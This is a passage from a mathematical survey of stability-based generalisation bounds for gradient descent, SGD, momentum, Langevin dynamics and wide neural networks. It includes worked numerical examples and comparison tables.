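Practical optimisers differ from plain SGD in ways that can affect the recursion. Momentum, for instance, adds a fraction $\rho$ of the accumulated previous steps to each step. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation.

Chen and colleagues studied two full-batch momentum methods on quadratic losses. They found a stability bound of order $T/n$ for the heavy-ball method with fixed momentum $\rho$, as for plain GD, and one of order $T^2/n$ for Nesterov's accelerated method, which raises the momentum during training. They conjectured that both bounds hold for every smooth convex loss. Attia and Koren later disproved this for Nesterov's method by showing that its uniform stability can worsen exponentially with the number of steps.

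Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, prove that SGD with either kind of momentum is stable for smooth convex losses when the momentum is constant. They measure stability by the average squared distance between the two weight vectors rather than the worst case, and they do not need a bound on the slope of the loss. Their stability bound is larger than that of plain SGD by a factor of order $(1-\rho)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 for $\rho=0.9$ and 1,000 for $\rho=0.99$. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk is still of order $1/\sqrt n$, the best possible rate.

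Computers also store weights with limited precision. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies weights that must be multiples of some spacing $\Delta$, so every update has to be rounded. For full-batch GD that rounds to the nearest multiple, the uniform stability is of order $T$ and does not depend on $n$.

A one-weight example similar to their proof shows why. Let each example be $z=0$ or $z=1$, let the loss be $-zLw$, and choose the step size so that the update before rounding is $\Delta$ times the share of ones. If 25,000 of 50,000 examples are ones, the update is $\Delta/2$, which rounds to zero, so the weight never moves. With 25,001 ones, the update rounds to $\Delta$ at every step, so the weights in the two runs are $100\Delta$ apart after 100 steps.

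The gap itself is far smaller than uniform stability suggests, because such ties are rare. If the examples are fair coin flips, the probability that exactly half of them are ones is 0.36%, and in general it is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Shin and Park prove that the gap for data of this two-valued kind is of order $T/\sqrt n$, compared with $T/n$ in exact arithmetic. SGD avoids most of the problem because its two runs usually draw the same example. With a single weight, rounding then never moves the runs further apart, so the bound is of order $T/n$. With two or more weights it rises to $T^2/n$ for $T\le n$.

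The results assume convex losses and exactly computed gradients. The model also leaves out the high-precision copy of the weights that much low-precision training keeps.

### Non-convex losses

The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so a step can multiply the distance by $1+\alpha\beta$. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the factor over one epoch is $1.1^{50{,}000}$, a number with about 2,070 digits. Exponential growth can actually occur, as Zhang and colleagues show by constructing a smooth non-convex loss for which the stability under constant steps is at least $e^{aT/2}/n^2$, where $a$ is proportional to the step size.

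Over a run, the factors multiply to about $e^{\beta\sum_t\alpha_t}$. For this product to grow only as a power of $T$, the step sizes must sum to the order of $\log T$, which is why Hardt and colleagues assume $\alpha_t\le c/t$. A difference arising at step $t$ then grows by a factor of at most $(T/t)^{\beta c}$ by the end of training.

The early steps are the dangerous ones, because they are the largest and have the most time to grow. SGD is partly protected, since it probably does not meet the changed example early on. The probability of meeting it in the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If that happens, the proof gives up and charges the largest possible loss, which is 1. Otherwise it runs the recursion from step $t_0$. Together,

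$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{1}{n-1}\left[\,t_0+\frac{2L^2}{\beta}\,(T/t_0)^{\beta c}\right].$$

The first term grows with $t_0$ and the second shrinks. Choosing $t_0$ to balance them gives

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac1{\beta c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}} .$$

For $n=50{,}000$, $L=\beta=1$ and ten epochs, so that $T=500{,}000$:

| $c$ | Sum of all the steps | Balancing $t_0$ | Bound |
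|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 41 | 29,000 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 137 | more than $n$ | 4.4 |

The bound is small for $c=1$, but the step sizes sum to only 13.7. A run with a constant step size of 0.1 reaches the same total in 137 steps, using less than 0.3% of the data.

A small example contradicts a sharper bound stated by Zhang and colleagues. For SGD that shuffles the data and cycles through it with step sizes $a/(\beta t)$, they give the bound $2L^2T^a/n^{1+a}$, which is 0.0004 instead of 0.04 for $a=1$ and the numbers above.

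Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ that starts at 0. In the first dataset, every example has the loss $-w^2/2$ for $|w|\le1$, continued as a straight line with slope $\pm1$ outside that range. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the weight never moves. The second dataset is the same except that one example has the loss $-w$. If SGD first uses that example at step $k$, the weight moves to $1/k$, and each later step $t$ multiplies it by at least $1+1/t$ until it reaches 1. The weight reaches 1 by step 500,000 whenever $k\le706$, which has probability $706/50{,}000$, or 1.4%. The loss on the example $-w$ then differs by at least 1 between the two runs, so the stability is at least 0.014, about 35 times the stated bound.

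The error seems to be in how the proof averages over the step at which the changed example first appears. The proof uses the expected distance given that the example has not appeared yet, which is of order $1/n$, but it needs the distance given that the example appears at the next step, which is of order $1/t$. The same argument with a general $a$ gives the exponent of Hardt and colleagues, so their bound has the right dependence on $T$ and $n$.

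Full-batch GD has no such grace period, because it uses the changed example from the first step. Suppose GD starts on a ridge with curvature $-1$ and takes steps of 0.1. With $L=1$, replacing one of 50,000 examples can shift the average gradient by $2L/n=0.00004$. The two runs then separate by 0.000004 at the first step. Each later step increases the distance by 10% and adds another 0.000004, so the distance exceeds 1 after 107 steps. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for GD on non-convex losses and concluded that it is not uniformly stable.

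In their experiments, they trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. They used convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent network on text. The distance between the two weight vectors grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the worst-case expansion evidently did not occur at most steps. The distance and the generalisation gap tended to rise together, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. On ImageNet the distance grew much faster when the changed example came at the start of an epoch than when it came at the end, which supports the burn-in argument.

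### The trade-off with convergence

Chen and colleagues derive the conflict between stability and fast convergence from two facts. For every data distribution, the expected excess risk is at most the uniform stability plus the optimisation error. But for smooth convex losses no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below $C/\sqrt n$ on every distribution, where $C$ depends on the curvature and the size of the weight space. In the worst case, therefore,

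$$\text{stability}+\text{optimisation error}\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose that an algorithm has stability $s(T)/n$ after $T$ steps and, like GD, an optimisation error that does not depend on $n$. This optimisation error is then at least $C/\sqrt n-s(T)/n$ for every $n$. Setting $\sqrt n=2s(T)/C$ gives the largest lower bound, $C^2/(4s(T))$. An algorithm whose stability bound grows more slowly must therefore converge more slowly.

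| Method, for smooth convex losses | Stability | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $T/n$ | $1/T$ |
| Heavy ball, fixed momentum (stability for quadratic losses) | $T/n$ | $1/T$ |
| Nesterov's method (stability for quadratic losses) | $T^2/n$ | $1/T^2$ |
| SGD with steps $t^{-a}$, $\tfrac23<a<1$ | $T^{1-a}/n$ | $1/T^{1-a}$ |

Ignoring constants, GD needs 100 steps to reach an optimisation error of 0.01 and Nesterov's method needs 10. Both then have a stability of $100/n$, or 0.002 for 50,000 examples. Nesterov's method therefore saves computation but does not make the result more stable.

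For a wide network in the kernel regime the conflict is severe, because fitting arbitrary labels takes a total training time (the sum of the step sizes) of at least order $n$. With $n = 50{,}000$, steps of size $1/t$ sum to only 13.7 over ten epochs, and reaching a sum of 50,000 would take about $e^{50{,}000}$ steps. Richards and Kuzborskij note that, under the decaying steps of Hardt and colleagues, the known convergence rates do not guarantee a training loss below a constant. The network can still learn a small part of the labels. Along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue $0.1n$, the error decays as $e^{-0.1s}$ in training time $s$, so a training time of 13.7 removes about three quarters of it.

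Better step sizes alone cannot remove the conflict, because uniform stability covers every dataset. A training procedure that can fit any labels also fits coin-flip labels, where the generalisation gap is at least $\tfrac12$. Its uniform stability is therefore at least $\tfrac12$, even when the labels are real. A useful bound requires stopping training before the procedure could fit random labels, changing the algorithm, or taking the data distribution into account.

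For linear models, Zhang and colleagues prove an on-average stability of order $1/n$ for any number of steps, with a penalty on the weights as small as order $1/n^4$, if the training inputs vary enough in every direction they span. But the theorem also limits the step size to the order of the penalty. With 50,000 examples and the smallest penalty, the step size would have to be on the order of $10^{-19}$.

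### Adding noise

Mou and colleagues change the algorithm to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise with variance $2\alpha_t/\tau$ to every weight at every step, where a larger $\tau$ means less noise. Non-convex losses can cause what they call "fence-sitting", where the weights are near a ridge between two minima and changing one example can decide which side they end up on. With noise, the side is random, and changing one example shifts the odds only slightly.

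The proof compares the probability distributions of the two weight vectors instead of the vectors themselves. Applying the same function to two random variables can never make their distributions easier to tell apart, so the shared part of each update adds nothing, whatever the curvature. The factor $1+\alpha\beta$ disappears. Only the changed example contributes, and the noise largely hides it. The stability is of order

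$$\frac1n\left(k_0+L\sqrt{\tau\sum_{t>k_0}\alpha_t}\right),$$

where $k_0$ is the first step at which $\alpha_t\tau L^2<1$. Constant steps are now possible. For $\tau=1$, ten epochs at a step of 0.1 and the usual $n$ and $L$, the value is about 0.0045.

That much noise would prevent the network from fitting anything. After long training, SGLD's training loss exceeds the minimum by an average of about $1/(2\tau)$ for each direction in which the loss curves upwards. A network with one output that interpolates $n$ examples can have up to $n$ such directions. With 50,000 of them, reaching a training loss of 0.01 requires $\tau$ to be 2.5 million. The bound is then about 0.1 if the step sizes sum to 10, and 1 if they sum to 1,000. Noise reduces the bound's dependence on training time from exponential to a square root, but whether the bound is informative at low training loss depends on the constants.

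Mou and colleagues prove a second bound by PAC-Bayesian methods, in which the contribution of early steps fades if large weights are penalised. It uses the gradients along the training path instead of the worst-case $L$, but it falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, proved bounds that do not grow with training time. None of these results carries over directly to GD or SGD without added noise.

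### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Another approach keeps the algorithm and assumes more about the loss. The training loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant $\mu$ if

$$\text{training loss}-\text{its minimum}\;\le\;\frac{\|\text{gradient}\|^2}{2\mu}$$

in the region that training visits. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, and GD converges geometrically even if the loss is not convex. Richards and Kuzborskij cite two works, by Charles and Papailiopoulos and by Lei and Ying, which show that under this condition the gap is of order

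$$\frac{\beta}{\mu}\cdot\frac1n .$$

The convergence proof of Du and colleagues implies the PL condition for wide networks near their starting weights, and the bound allows constant steps and zero training loss. But $\mu$ depends on $n$. Richards and Kuzborskij point out that, for typical random inputs in $d$ dimensions, $\beta/\mu$ grows like $n/d$. This growth cancels the factor $1/n$ in the bound, so the bound does not improve with more data.

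The cancellation occurs in the two-layer ReLU network with inputs of length 1, where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, divided by $n$. The matrix's eigenvalues average $\tfrac12$, so $\mu$ is at most $1/(2n)$. The loss on a single example has curvature $\tfrac12$ along its own gradient, so $\beta$ is at least $\tfrac12$. The bound is therefore at least 1 for every $n$, which is larger than the loss of $\tfrac12$ from always predicting zero when the labels are $\pm1$.

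This is again because the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) constant describes the direction in which training is slowest. Only labels that are hard to fit depend on that direction, but a bound based on the constant has to cover them too. Richards and Kuzborskij avoid the PL condition by relying on the width of the network instead.

### Homogeneous networks

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous: multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by $c^H$, where $H$ is the number of layers. Normalised layers, which divide by the length of their weights, do not count towards $H$. Classification depends only on the sign of the output, and therefore only on the direction of the weight vector. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use this to prove bounds that allow steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ for $H=3$, where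 earlier non-convex results needed $1/t$. In their experiment with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps of order $1/t$.

They follow the direction $v=w/\|w\|$ on the unit sphere. A step of size $\alpha_t$ on the weights acts on the direction like a step of size

$$\tilde\alpha_t=\alpha_t\,\|w_t\|^{H-2}.$$

Their loss is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the output for a wrong one. Each wrong prediction shrinks the weights. If $\ell$ is the loss of the current direction and $\tilde\alpha_t=c/t$, each step multiplies the squared length of the weights by about $1-2Hc\ell/t$, so the length falls as $t^{-Hc\ell}$. For $H=3$, the step on the weights is $\tilde\alpha_t/\|w_t\|$, which is of order $t^{-1+3c\ell}$, or $1/\sqrt t$ if $3c\ell=\tfrac12$.

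The steps on the sphere still shrink as $1/t$ and sum to about $\log T$, as in the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because the larger steps on the weights compensate for the shrinking weights. The weights keep shrinking only while the loss stays above zero, so the theorem has to assume that the training loss on the sphere stays above half of the lowest possible test loss throughout training, and that this lowest test loss is positive.

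The assumption rules out interpolation. Ma and colleagues show that something like this assumption is unavoidable when labels are noisy, because if the training loss is below half the optimal test loss, the test loss exceeds it by at least that same amount. The assumption also rules out clean labels that the network can represent, for which the lowest test loss is zero.

The guarantee is weak even where it applies. After $T$ steps on $n$ examples, the bound is a constant times $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$, where $m$ grows with the curvature and with the ratio of the largest loss to the lowest test loss. In the paper's own example, a smooth loss with values between 1 and 2.8 on the sphere, $m$ is at least 34. With 50,000 examples, the bound is then about 0.88 after one epoch and 8.2 after ten, which is about three times the largest possible loss.

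## Stability bounds for overparameterised networks

Richards and Kuzborskij use on-average stability because uniform stability gives no useful bound for a procedure that can fit any labels. They also replace the shrinking step sizes of Hardt and colleagues with a condition on the network's width, so the step size $\eta$ can stay constant. Their network is the two-layer one from the earlier sections, but with a smooth, bounded activation $\phi$, such as tanh or the sigmoid, instead of ReLU. They train the hidden weights by full-batch gradient descent on half the squared error.

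### Why a wide network's loss is nearly convex

A small enough gradient step increases the distance between two runs only where the loss curves downwards. The curvature matrix (Hessian) of the loss on one example is

$$\nabla^2\ell=\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f .$$

The first term of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so any downward curvature comes from the second. Each hidden unit contributes to the output separately, so $\nabla^2 f$ is block diagonal, with one block $\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\phi''(\mathbf w_r\cdot\mathbf x)\,\mathbf x\mathbf x^\top$ per unit. For inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues of $\nabla^2 f$ are at most $\max|\phi''|/\sqrt m$ in absolute value. The downward curvature of the loss is therefore at most a constant times the prediction error, divided by $\sqrt m$.

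For tanh, $|\phi''|$ never exceeds 0.77. The table assumes errors of at most 1 and a total training time $\eta T$ of 100.

| Width | Most negative curvature possible | Largest factor by which the distance can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.077 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | −0.0077 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.00077 | 1.08 |

This calculation suggests that a width of order $(\eta T)^2$ is enough, but it ignores the distance between the two runs. Stability depends on the curvature along the whole line between them, where prediction errors can exceed those at the ends by a constant times the line's length. Richards and Kuzborskij's lower bound on the curvature is therefore of order $-\max(1,\text{distance between the runs})/\sqrt m$.

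They bound the distance through the training loss. Each step lowers the loss by at least $\frac\eta2\|\text{gradient}\|^2$, so the sum of $\eta\|\text{gradient}\|^2$ over the run is at most twice the initial loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights then travel at most order $\sqrt{\eta t}$ in $t$ steps, and the two runs can be no further apart than twice that. The curvature is thus at least of order $-\sqrt{\eta t/m}$, and one step multiplies the distance by at most

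$$1+\text{const}\cdot\eta\sqrt{\frac{\eta t}{m}} .$$

The product of these factors over $t$ steps stays below a constant if $\eta t\sqrt{\eta t/m}$ does, which requires the width $m$ to be at least of order $(\eta t)^3$. A training time of $\eta t = 100$ then requires a million units, up to constants.

### The gap depends on the training loss along the path

What remains is the push that the replaced example gives to one run and not the other. Hardt and colleagues charge each such push at the largest slope the loss can have. Richards and Kuzborskij use a property of the squared loss: the squared length of its gradient on an example is at most a constant times the loss on that example. An example that the network already fits hardly pushes the runs apart. Averaged over which example is replaced, the squared distance after $T$ steps is at most of order

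$$\frac{\eta^2T}{n^2}\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E[\text{training loss at step }t],$$

and the expected gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\eta T}{n}\Bigl(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Bigr)\times\text{the average training loss over the run}.$$

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the training loss starts at $\tfrac12$ and falls by 1% per step. The losses then sum to at most 50, however long the run. With 50,000 examples and constants ignored, the bound on the generalisation gap is at most 0.0001, as long as $\eta T$ is well below $n$. If the loss stayed at $\tfrac12$, the bound would grow with every step.

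The average training loss has its own bound. For a convex loss, gradient descent competes with any fixed set of weights $W$, paying a price of order $\|W-W_0\|^2/(\eta T)$ for the distance of $W$ from the start $W_0$. Here the loss is only nearly convex, which adds an error of order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. To keep this below $1/(\eta T)$, the width must be of order $(\eta T)^5$, and this is where the larger exponent in the paper's simplified bounds comes from. At that width, the average training loss is at most

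$$\Delta=\min_{W}\Bigl\{\text{training loss of }W+\text{const}\cdot\frac{\|W-W_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Bigr\},$$

and the gap is at most of order $\frac{\eta T}{n}\bigl(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\bigr)\,\mathbb E[\Delta]$.

### From the gap to the test loss

If the labels carry no noise and some network at distance $D$ from the initialisation fits all the training examples, then $\Delta$ is at most of order $D^2/(\eta T)$. For training times $\eta T$ up to $n$, the gap is of order $D^2/n$ and the test loss is of order $D^2/(\eta T)$. The test loss is smallest at $\eta T=n$, where it is also of order $D^2/n$. The width at that point is of order $n^5$, or about $3\times10^{23}$ for 50,000 examples.

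On random labels, the test loss is at least $\tfrac12$, so the theorem implies that $D^2$ grows in proportion to $n$. The bound can therefore be small for real labels but useless for random ones.

The tangent-kernel bound of Arora and colleagues follows as a special case. One of the candidates $W$ in the minimum is the shortest weight change that fits the labels in the linearised network. Its squared length is $\mathbf y^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf y$, where $\mathbf H$ is the kernel matrix at the start, and substituting it gives a test loss of order $\mathbf y^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf y/n$. Since the mean absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, it is of order $\sqrt{\mathbf y^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf y/n}$, which matches the earlier bound. The minimum also covers every other network, so the new bound is at least as tight, up to constants. The proof doesn't compare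 training with gradient descent on a kernel, and the general bound holds for any starting weights, random or not. However, it holds on average over training sets instead of with high probability, and it excludes ReLU.

With noisy labels, let $D$ be the distance to weights whose test loss equals the noise level. The theorem then gives, up to constants,

$$\mathbb E[\text{test loss}]\;\le\;\Bigl(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Bigl(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Bigr)\Bigr)\Bigl(\text{noise level}+\frac{D^2}{\eta T}\Bigr).$$

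With $n=10{,}000$, a noise level of 0.5, $D=1$ and all constants set to 1, the bound behaves as follows.

| Training time $\eta T$ | Bound on the test loss | Width $(\eta T)^5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.601 | $10^5$ |
| 100 | 0.515 | $10^{10}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.556 | $10^{15}$ |
| 10,000 | 1.500 | $10^{20}$ |

The best stopping time is of order $\sqrt n$, which gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. If training stops at $n^{a}$ for any $a$ between 0 and 1, the test loss tends to the noise level as $n$ grows, provided $D$ stays fixed. Fitting every noisy label requires a training time of at least order $n$, at which point the bound on the test loss is three times the noise level. Richards and Kuzborskij acknowledge that tying the width to the training time builds early stopping into the theorem. The theorem therefore does not cover a network of fixed width trained indefinitely on the same $n$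 examples.

### Narrower networks for the squared loss

Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, keep this setting and reduce the width required for the full test-loss bound from $(\eta T)^5$ to $(\eta T)^3$. Richards and Kuzborskij bounded the distance between the two runs by adding up how far each moved from the start, without using the fact that the runs share all but one example. Lei and colleagues use this overlap to bound the distance by order $(\eta t)^{3/2}/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\eta t}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta t=100$, that is 0.1 instead of 10.

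They also show that the weights stay close to a good reference network unless gradient descent reaches a lower test loss than that network, in which case it has already found a good solution. If the reference network is better than every set of weights on the path, near-convexity keeps gradient descent from drifting away from it. When the reference network is a fixed distance from the initial weights and $\eta T$ is of order $\sqrt n$, the expected squared distance between the weights and the reference network stays bounded as $n$ grows.

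Their rates depend on an exponent $r$ between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly nearby networks approach the best test loss as the allowed distance increases. If the best network lies at a fixed distance, $r=1$. The excess risk is of order $n^{-r/(1+r)}$ with noisy labels and of order $n^{-r}$ when the best test loss is zero. For $r=1$, noisy labels and 10,000 examples, the required width falls from $n^{5/2}=10^{10}$ to $n^{3/2}=10^6$, again ignoring constants.

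The noisy rate equals the minimax rate for kernel regression, $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, with smoothness $2\beta=r$ and the least favourable capacity, $\gamma=1$. Kernel proofs give a faster rate when the eigenvalues decay faster, but the stability argument does not use the eigenvalues.

Lei and colleagues also cover SGD, where the training loss can rise from one step to the next. They prove by induction that the weights still move at most order $\sqrt{\eta T}$. SGD attains the same rates as gradient descent with $n$ gradient evaluations in total, whereas gradient descent at $r=1$ needs order $n^{3/2}$. With 10,000 examples, SGD needs 10,000 evaluations and gradient descent about a million. The SGD guarantee applies to the average test loss over the run, not the loss at the last step.

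### Logistic loss and logarithmic width

In classification the width can be much smaller. The logistic loss has a slope that is never larger than the loss itself, and Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, build their analysis on this. In the Hessian, the slope takes the place of the prediction error $f-y$, so the most negative curvature is of order

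$$-\frac{\text{training loss}}{\sqrt m}.$$

The loss surface around the weights becomes closer to convex as the training loss falls. The growth factors over a run multiply to at most $\exp\bigl(\frac{\text{const}}{\sqrt m}\,\eta\sum_t\text{training loss}_t\bigr)$, where $m$ is the width and $\eta$ is the step size. The quantity $\eta\sum_t\text{training loss}_t$ is of order $D^2$, where $D$ is the distance to a reference network with very small training loss. A width of order $D^4$ is therefore enough to keep the product bounded, however many steps training takes.

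The proof again needs to control the loss at points between the two runs. Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that if $\sqrt m$ exceeds a constant times the squared distance between two points, the training loss anywhere on the line segment joining them is at most a constant times the larger of the losses at the two points. A quasi-convex function would satisfy this bound with a constant of 1, however far apart the points are.

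Under these conditions the training loss after $T$ steps is of order $D^2/(\eta T)$ and the gap is of order $D^2/n$. The distance has to be that of a network with a training loss of about $1/T$. If the tangent features at the start separate the classes with NTK margin $\gamma$ and the initial outputs are bounded, this distance is of order $\log(T)/\gamma$. After about $n$ steps, the test loss is then of order

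$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2n}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with a width of order $\log^4(n)/\gamma^4$. The exponential tail of the logistic loss is what makes the logarithms possible. For a loss that falls only as $1/u^2$ in the margin $u$, the same argument gives a gap of order $T/n$ and a width of order $T^2$.

The required width can be large even though it grows slowly with $n$. For softplus units, $\gamma=0.1$, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the explicit constants give a width of about 18 billion, even if the initial outputs are zero. The explicit bound on the gap is about 20 in this case and does not fall below $\tfrac12$ until there are nearly a million examples.

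Training for a sufficiently large multiple of $n$ steps brings the training loss below $\log(2)/n$, at which point the network classifies every training example correctly. The theorem therefore gives the zero training error and the test loss tending to zero that Du and colleagues asked for, and its proof is algorithm-dependent. It requires labels that the tangent features can separate with a margin, so it does not cover the interpolation of noise.

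### Deep networks, other architectures and other optimisers

With several hidden layers, the Hessian of the output no longer splits into one block per unit, and its size depends on how far the weights have moved. Puyu Wang and co-workers extended the near-convexity argument to three-layer networks in 2023, with an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2025), Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar prove a version for any number $L$ of hidden layers. They use an earlier result that the output's Hessian has size at most of order $R^{3L}/\sqrt m$ within a distance $R$ of a Gaussian initialisation, and show by induction over the steps that gradient descent stays within such a distance.

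For data with NTK margin $\gamma$ and the logistic loss, the test loss after about $n$ steps is of order $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$. The width is polylogarithmic in $n$, but the condition on the distance $D$ to the reference network becomes severe with depth:

$$m\;\ge\;\text{const}_L\cdot(6D)^{6L+4}.$$

For three hidden layers and a width of one million, $D$ can be at most 0.31 if we ignore the depth-dependent constant. With a margin of 0.1, the guaranteed reference network with a training loss of 0.01 is at a distance of about 46.

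Their bound also has a form that uses only the training curve. If the step size is small enough for the training loss to fall at every step, the expected gap is at most

$$\frac{2.2}{n}\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E[\text{training loss at step }t].$$

Taheri and colleagues computed this bound for networks with two hidden layers on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 2,000 to 12,000 images and widths of 250 to 600. The resulting curves were informative and close to the measured gap, which is unusual for a generalisation bound. However, the experiments do not test the theorem itself, because the width condition cannot be checked in practice and the researchers used single runs instead of averages over training sets.

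For noisy labels, they prove that gradient descent stopped after $\sqrt n$ steps has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the network's width is of order $n^{3L+3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 10,000 examples, that width is of order $10^{24}$.

Similar arguments now cover Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a trainable one-dimensional function on each connection, here a combination of splines, instead of a single weight. In *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train both layers of a two-layer network of this kind. With NTK margin $\gamma$ and polylogarithmic width, their bound on the test loss is of order $1/(\gamma^4n)$. This is larger than the bound for ordinary two-layer networks by a factor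 of $1/\gamma^2$, so at $\gamma=0.1$ it takes a hundred times as many examples to guarantee the same loss.

Wang and colleagues also add noise to the gradients to guarantee differential privacy, a strong form of stability that limits how much any one example can affect the distribution of the output. For privacy level $\epsilon$ and input dimension $d$, the test loss averaged over the run is then of order $\sqrt d/(\gamma^4n\epsilon)$. The guarantee holds only for polylogarithmic widths, so the width has an upper limit as well as the minimum that their theory sets without noise.

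Cayci (2025) analyses stochastic Gauss–Newton instead of gradient descent in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*. The method rescales each gradient by a matrix built from the output gradients seen so far, so it takes longer steps in directions where the output has changed little. A damping term limits this rescaling, and a projection after every step keeps the weights in a fixed region around their starting values. For deep smooth networks, the training loss approaches the lowest value in that region even without a lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues. The proof of uniform stability requires such a bound, and the stability guarantee improves as the smallest eigenvalue along the path grows. Adjusting the damping to improve either the training-loss guarantee or the stability guarantee weakens the other.

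All these proofs bound second derivatives, so they exclude ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. The sharpest rates for ReLU networks come from methods other than stability. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* uses Rademacher complexity to prove a rate of $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$, which depends polynomially on depth, whereas the stability bound for smooth networks depends exponentially on it. The same paper reports that Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved a rate of $1/(\gamma^2n)$ for two-layer networks with width of order $1/\gamma^8$. This rate, first proved through stability for smooth two-layer networks, can therefore also be proved without it.

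The rates in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors. $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to a network with the best possible loss.

| Result | Loss | Activation | Hidden layers | Width | Test loss or excess risk | Assumption on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | squared | smooth, bounded | 1 | $(\eta T)^5$ | $D^2/n$ without noise, $1/\sqrt n$ with noise | fixed $D$ |
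| Lei and colleagues (2022) | squared | smooth, bounded | 1 | $(\eta T)^3$ | $n^{-r}$ without noise, $n^{-r/(1+r)}$ with noise | nearby networks approach the best loss at rate $r$ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | logistic | smooth | 1 | $\log^4(n)/\gamma^4$ | $1/(\gamma^2n)$ | NTK margin $\gamma$ |
| Taheri and colleagues | logistic | smooth | $L$ | $\mathrm{polylog}(n)/\gamma^{6L+4}$ | $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$ | NTK margin $\gamma$ |
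| Taheri and colleagues, noisy labels | logistic | smooth | $L$ | $n^{3L+3}$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | fixed $D$ |
| Wang and colleagues | logistic | trainable splines | 1 | $\mathrm{polylog}(n)$ | $1/(\gamma^4n)$ | NTK margin $\gamma$ |

### Whether the bounds go beyond kernels

Richards and Kuzborskij present their analysis as free of the neural tangent kernel, and in one sense it is. No kernel appears in the theorem or its proof, and the minimum in $\Delta$ is over all networks, including those that have learned useful features. Lei and colleagues place their results outside the kernel regime because their step size does not shrink with the width or the sample size.

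The width conditions nevertheless keep the network close to its linearisation. By Taylor's theorem, a network whose weights have moved a distance $R$ differs from its first-order expansion at initialisation by at most order $R^2/\sqrt m$. In the squared-loss theorems $R^2$ is at most of order $\eta T$, so the difference is at most of order $(\eta T)^{-1/2}$ at width $(\eta T)^3$ and $(\eta T)^{-3/2}$ at width $(\eta T)^5$. Both bounds tend to zero as the training time grows, whatever the step size.

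At the larger width, the trained network is also close to a predictor that a kernel method could return. The gradients stay nearly the same throughout training, so the total weight change is a linear combination of the $n$ initial gradients, up to an error of order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/\sqrt m=1/(\eta T)$. The trained network is then within order $1/(\eta T)$ of its initial output plus a linear combination of $n$ fixed functions. Hsu's dimension count applies to such combinations. A network that meets the condition $m\ge(\eta T)^5$ and trains for a long time therefore needs about as many examples as a kernel method to learn an unknown parity to small squared error.

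For the logistic loss, Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that gradient descent stays within $4D$ of its starting point when $\sqrt m \ge 64D^2\max|\phi''|$ and inputs have length at most 1. The second-order term in the expansion is then at most $\tfrac18$ on every input. A loss of 0.0001 requires an output of about 9, so a correction of $\tfrac18$ matters only for inputs very near the boundary between the classes.

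The same limit applies to the reference network, which might otherwise have been a feature-learning solution. Within distance $D$ of initialisation, the second-order term is at most $1/128$. If the initial outputs are zero and the reference network outputs at least 1 in the correct direction on every training example, the linearised network with the same weights outputs at least 0.99 in that direction. The tangent features then separate the training set with a margin of at least $0.99/D$, so $D$ is at least $0.99/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the best margin those features can achieve. Searching over all nearby networks can improve such a bound only by logarithmic factors.

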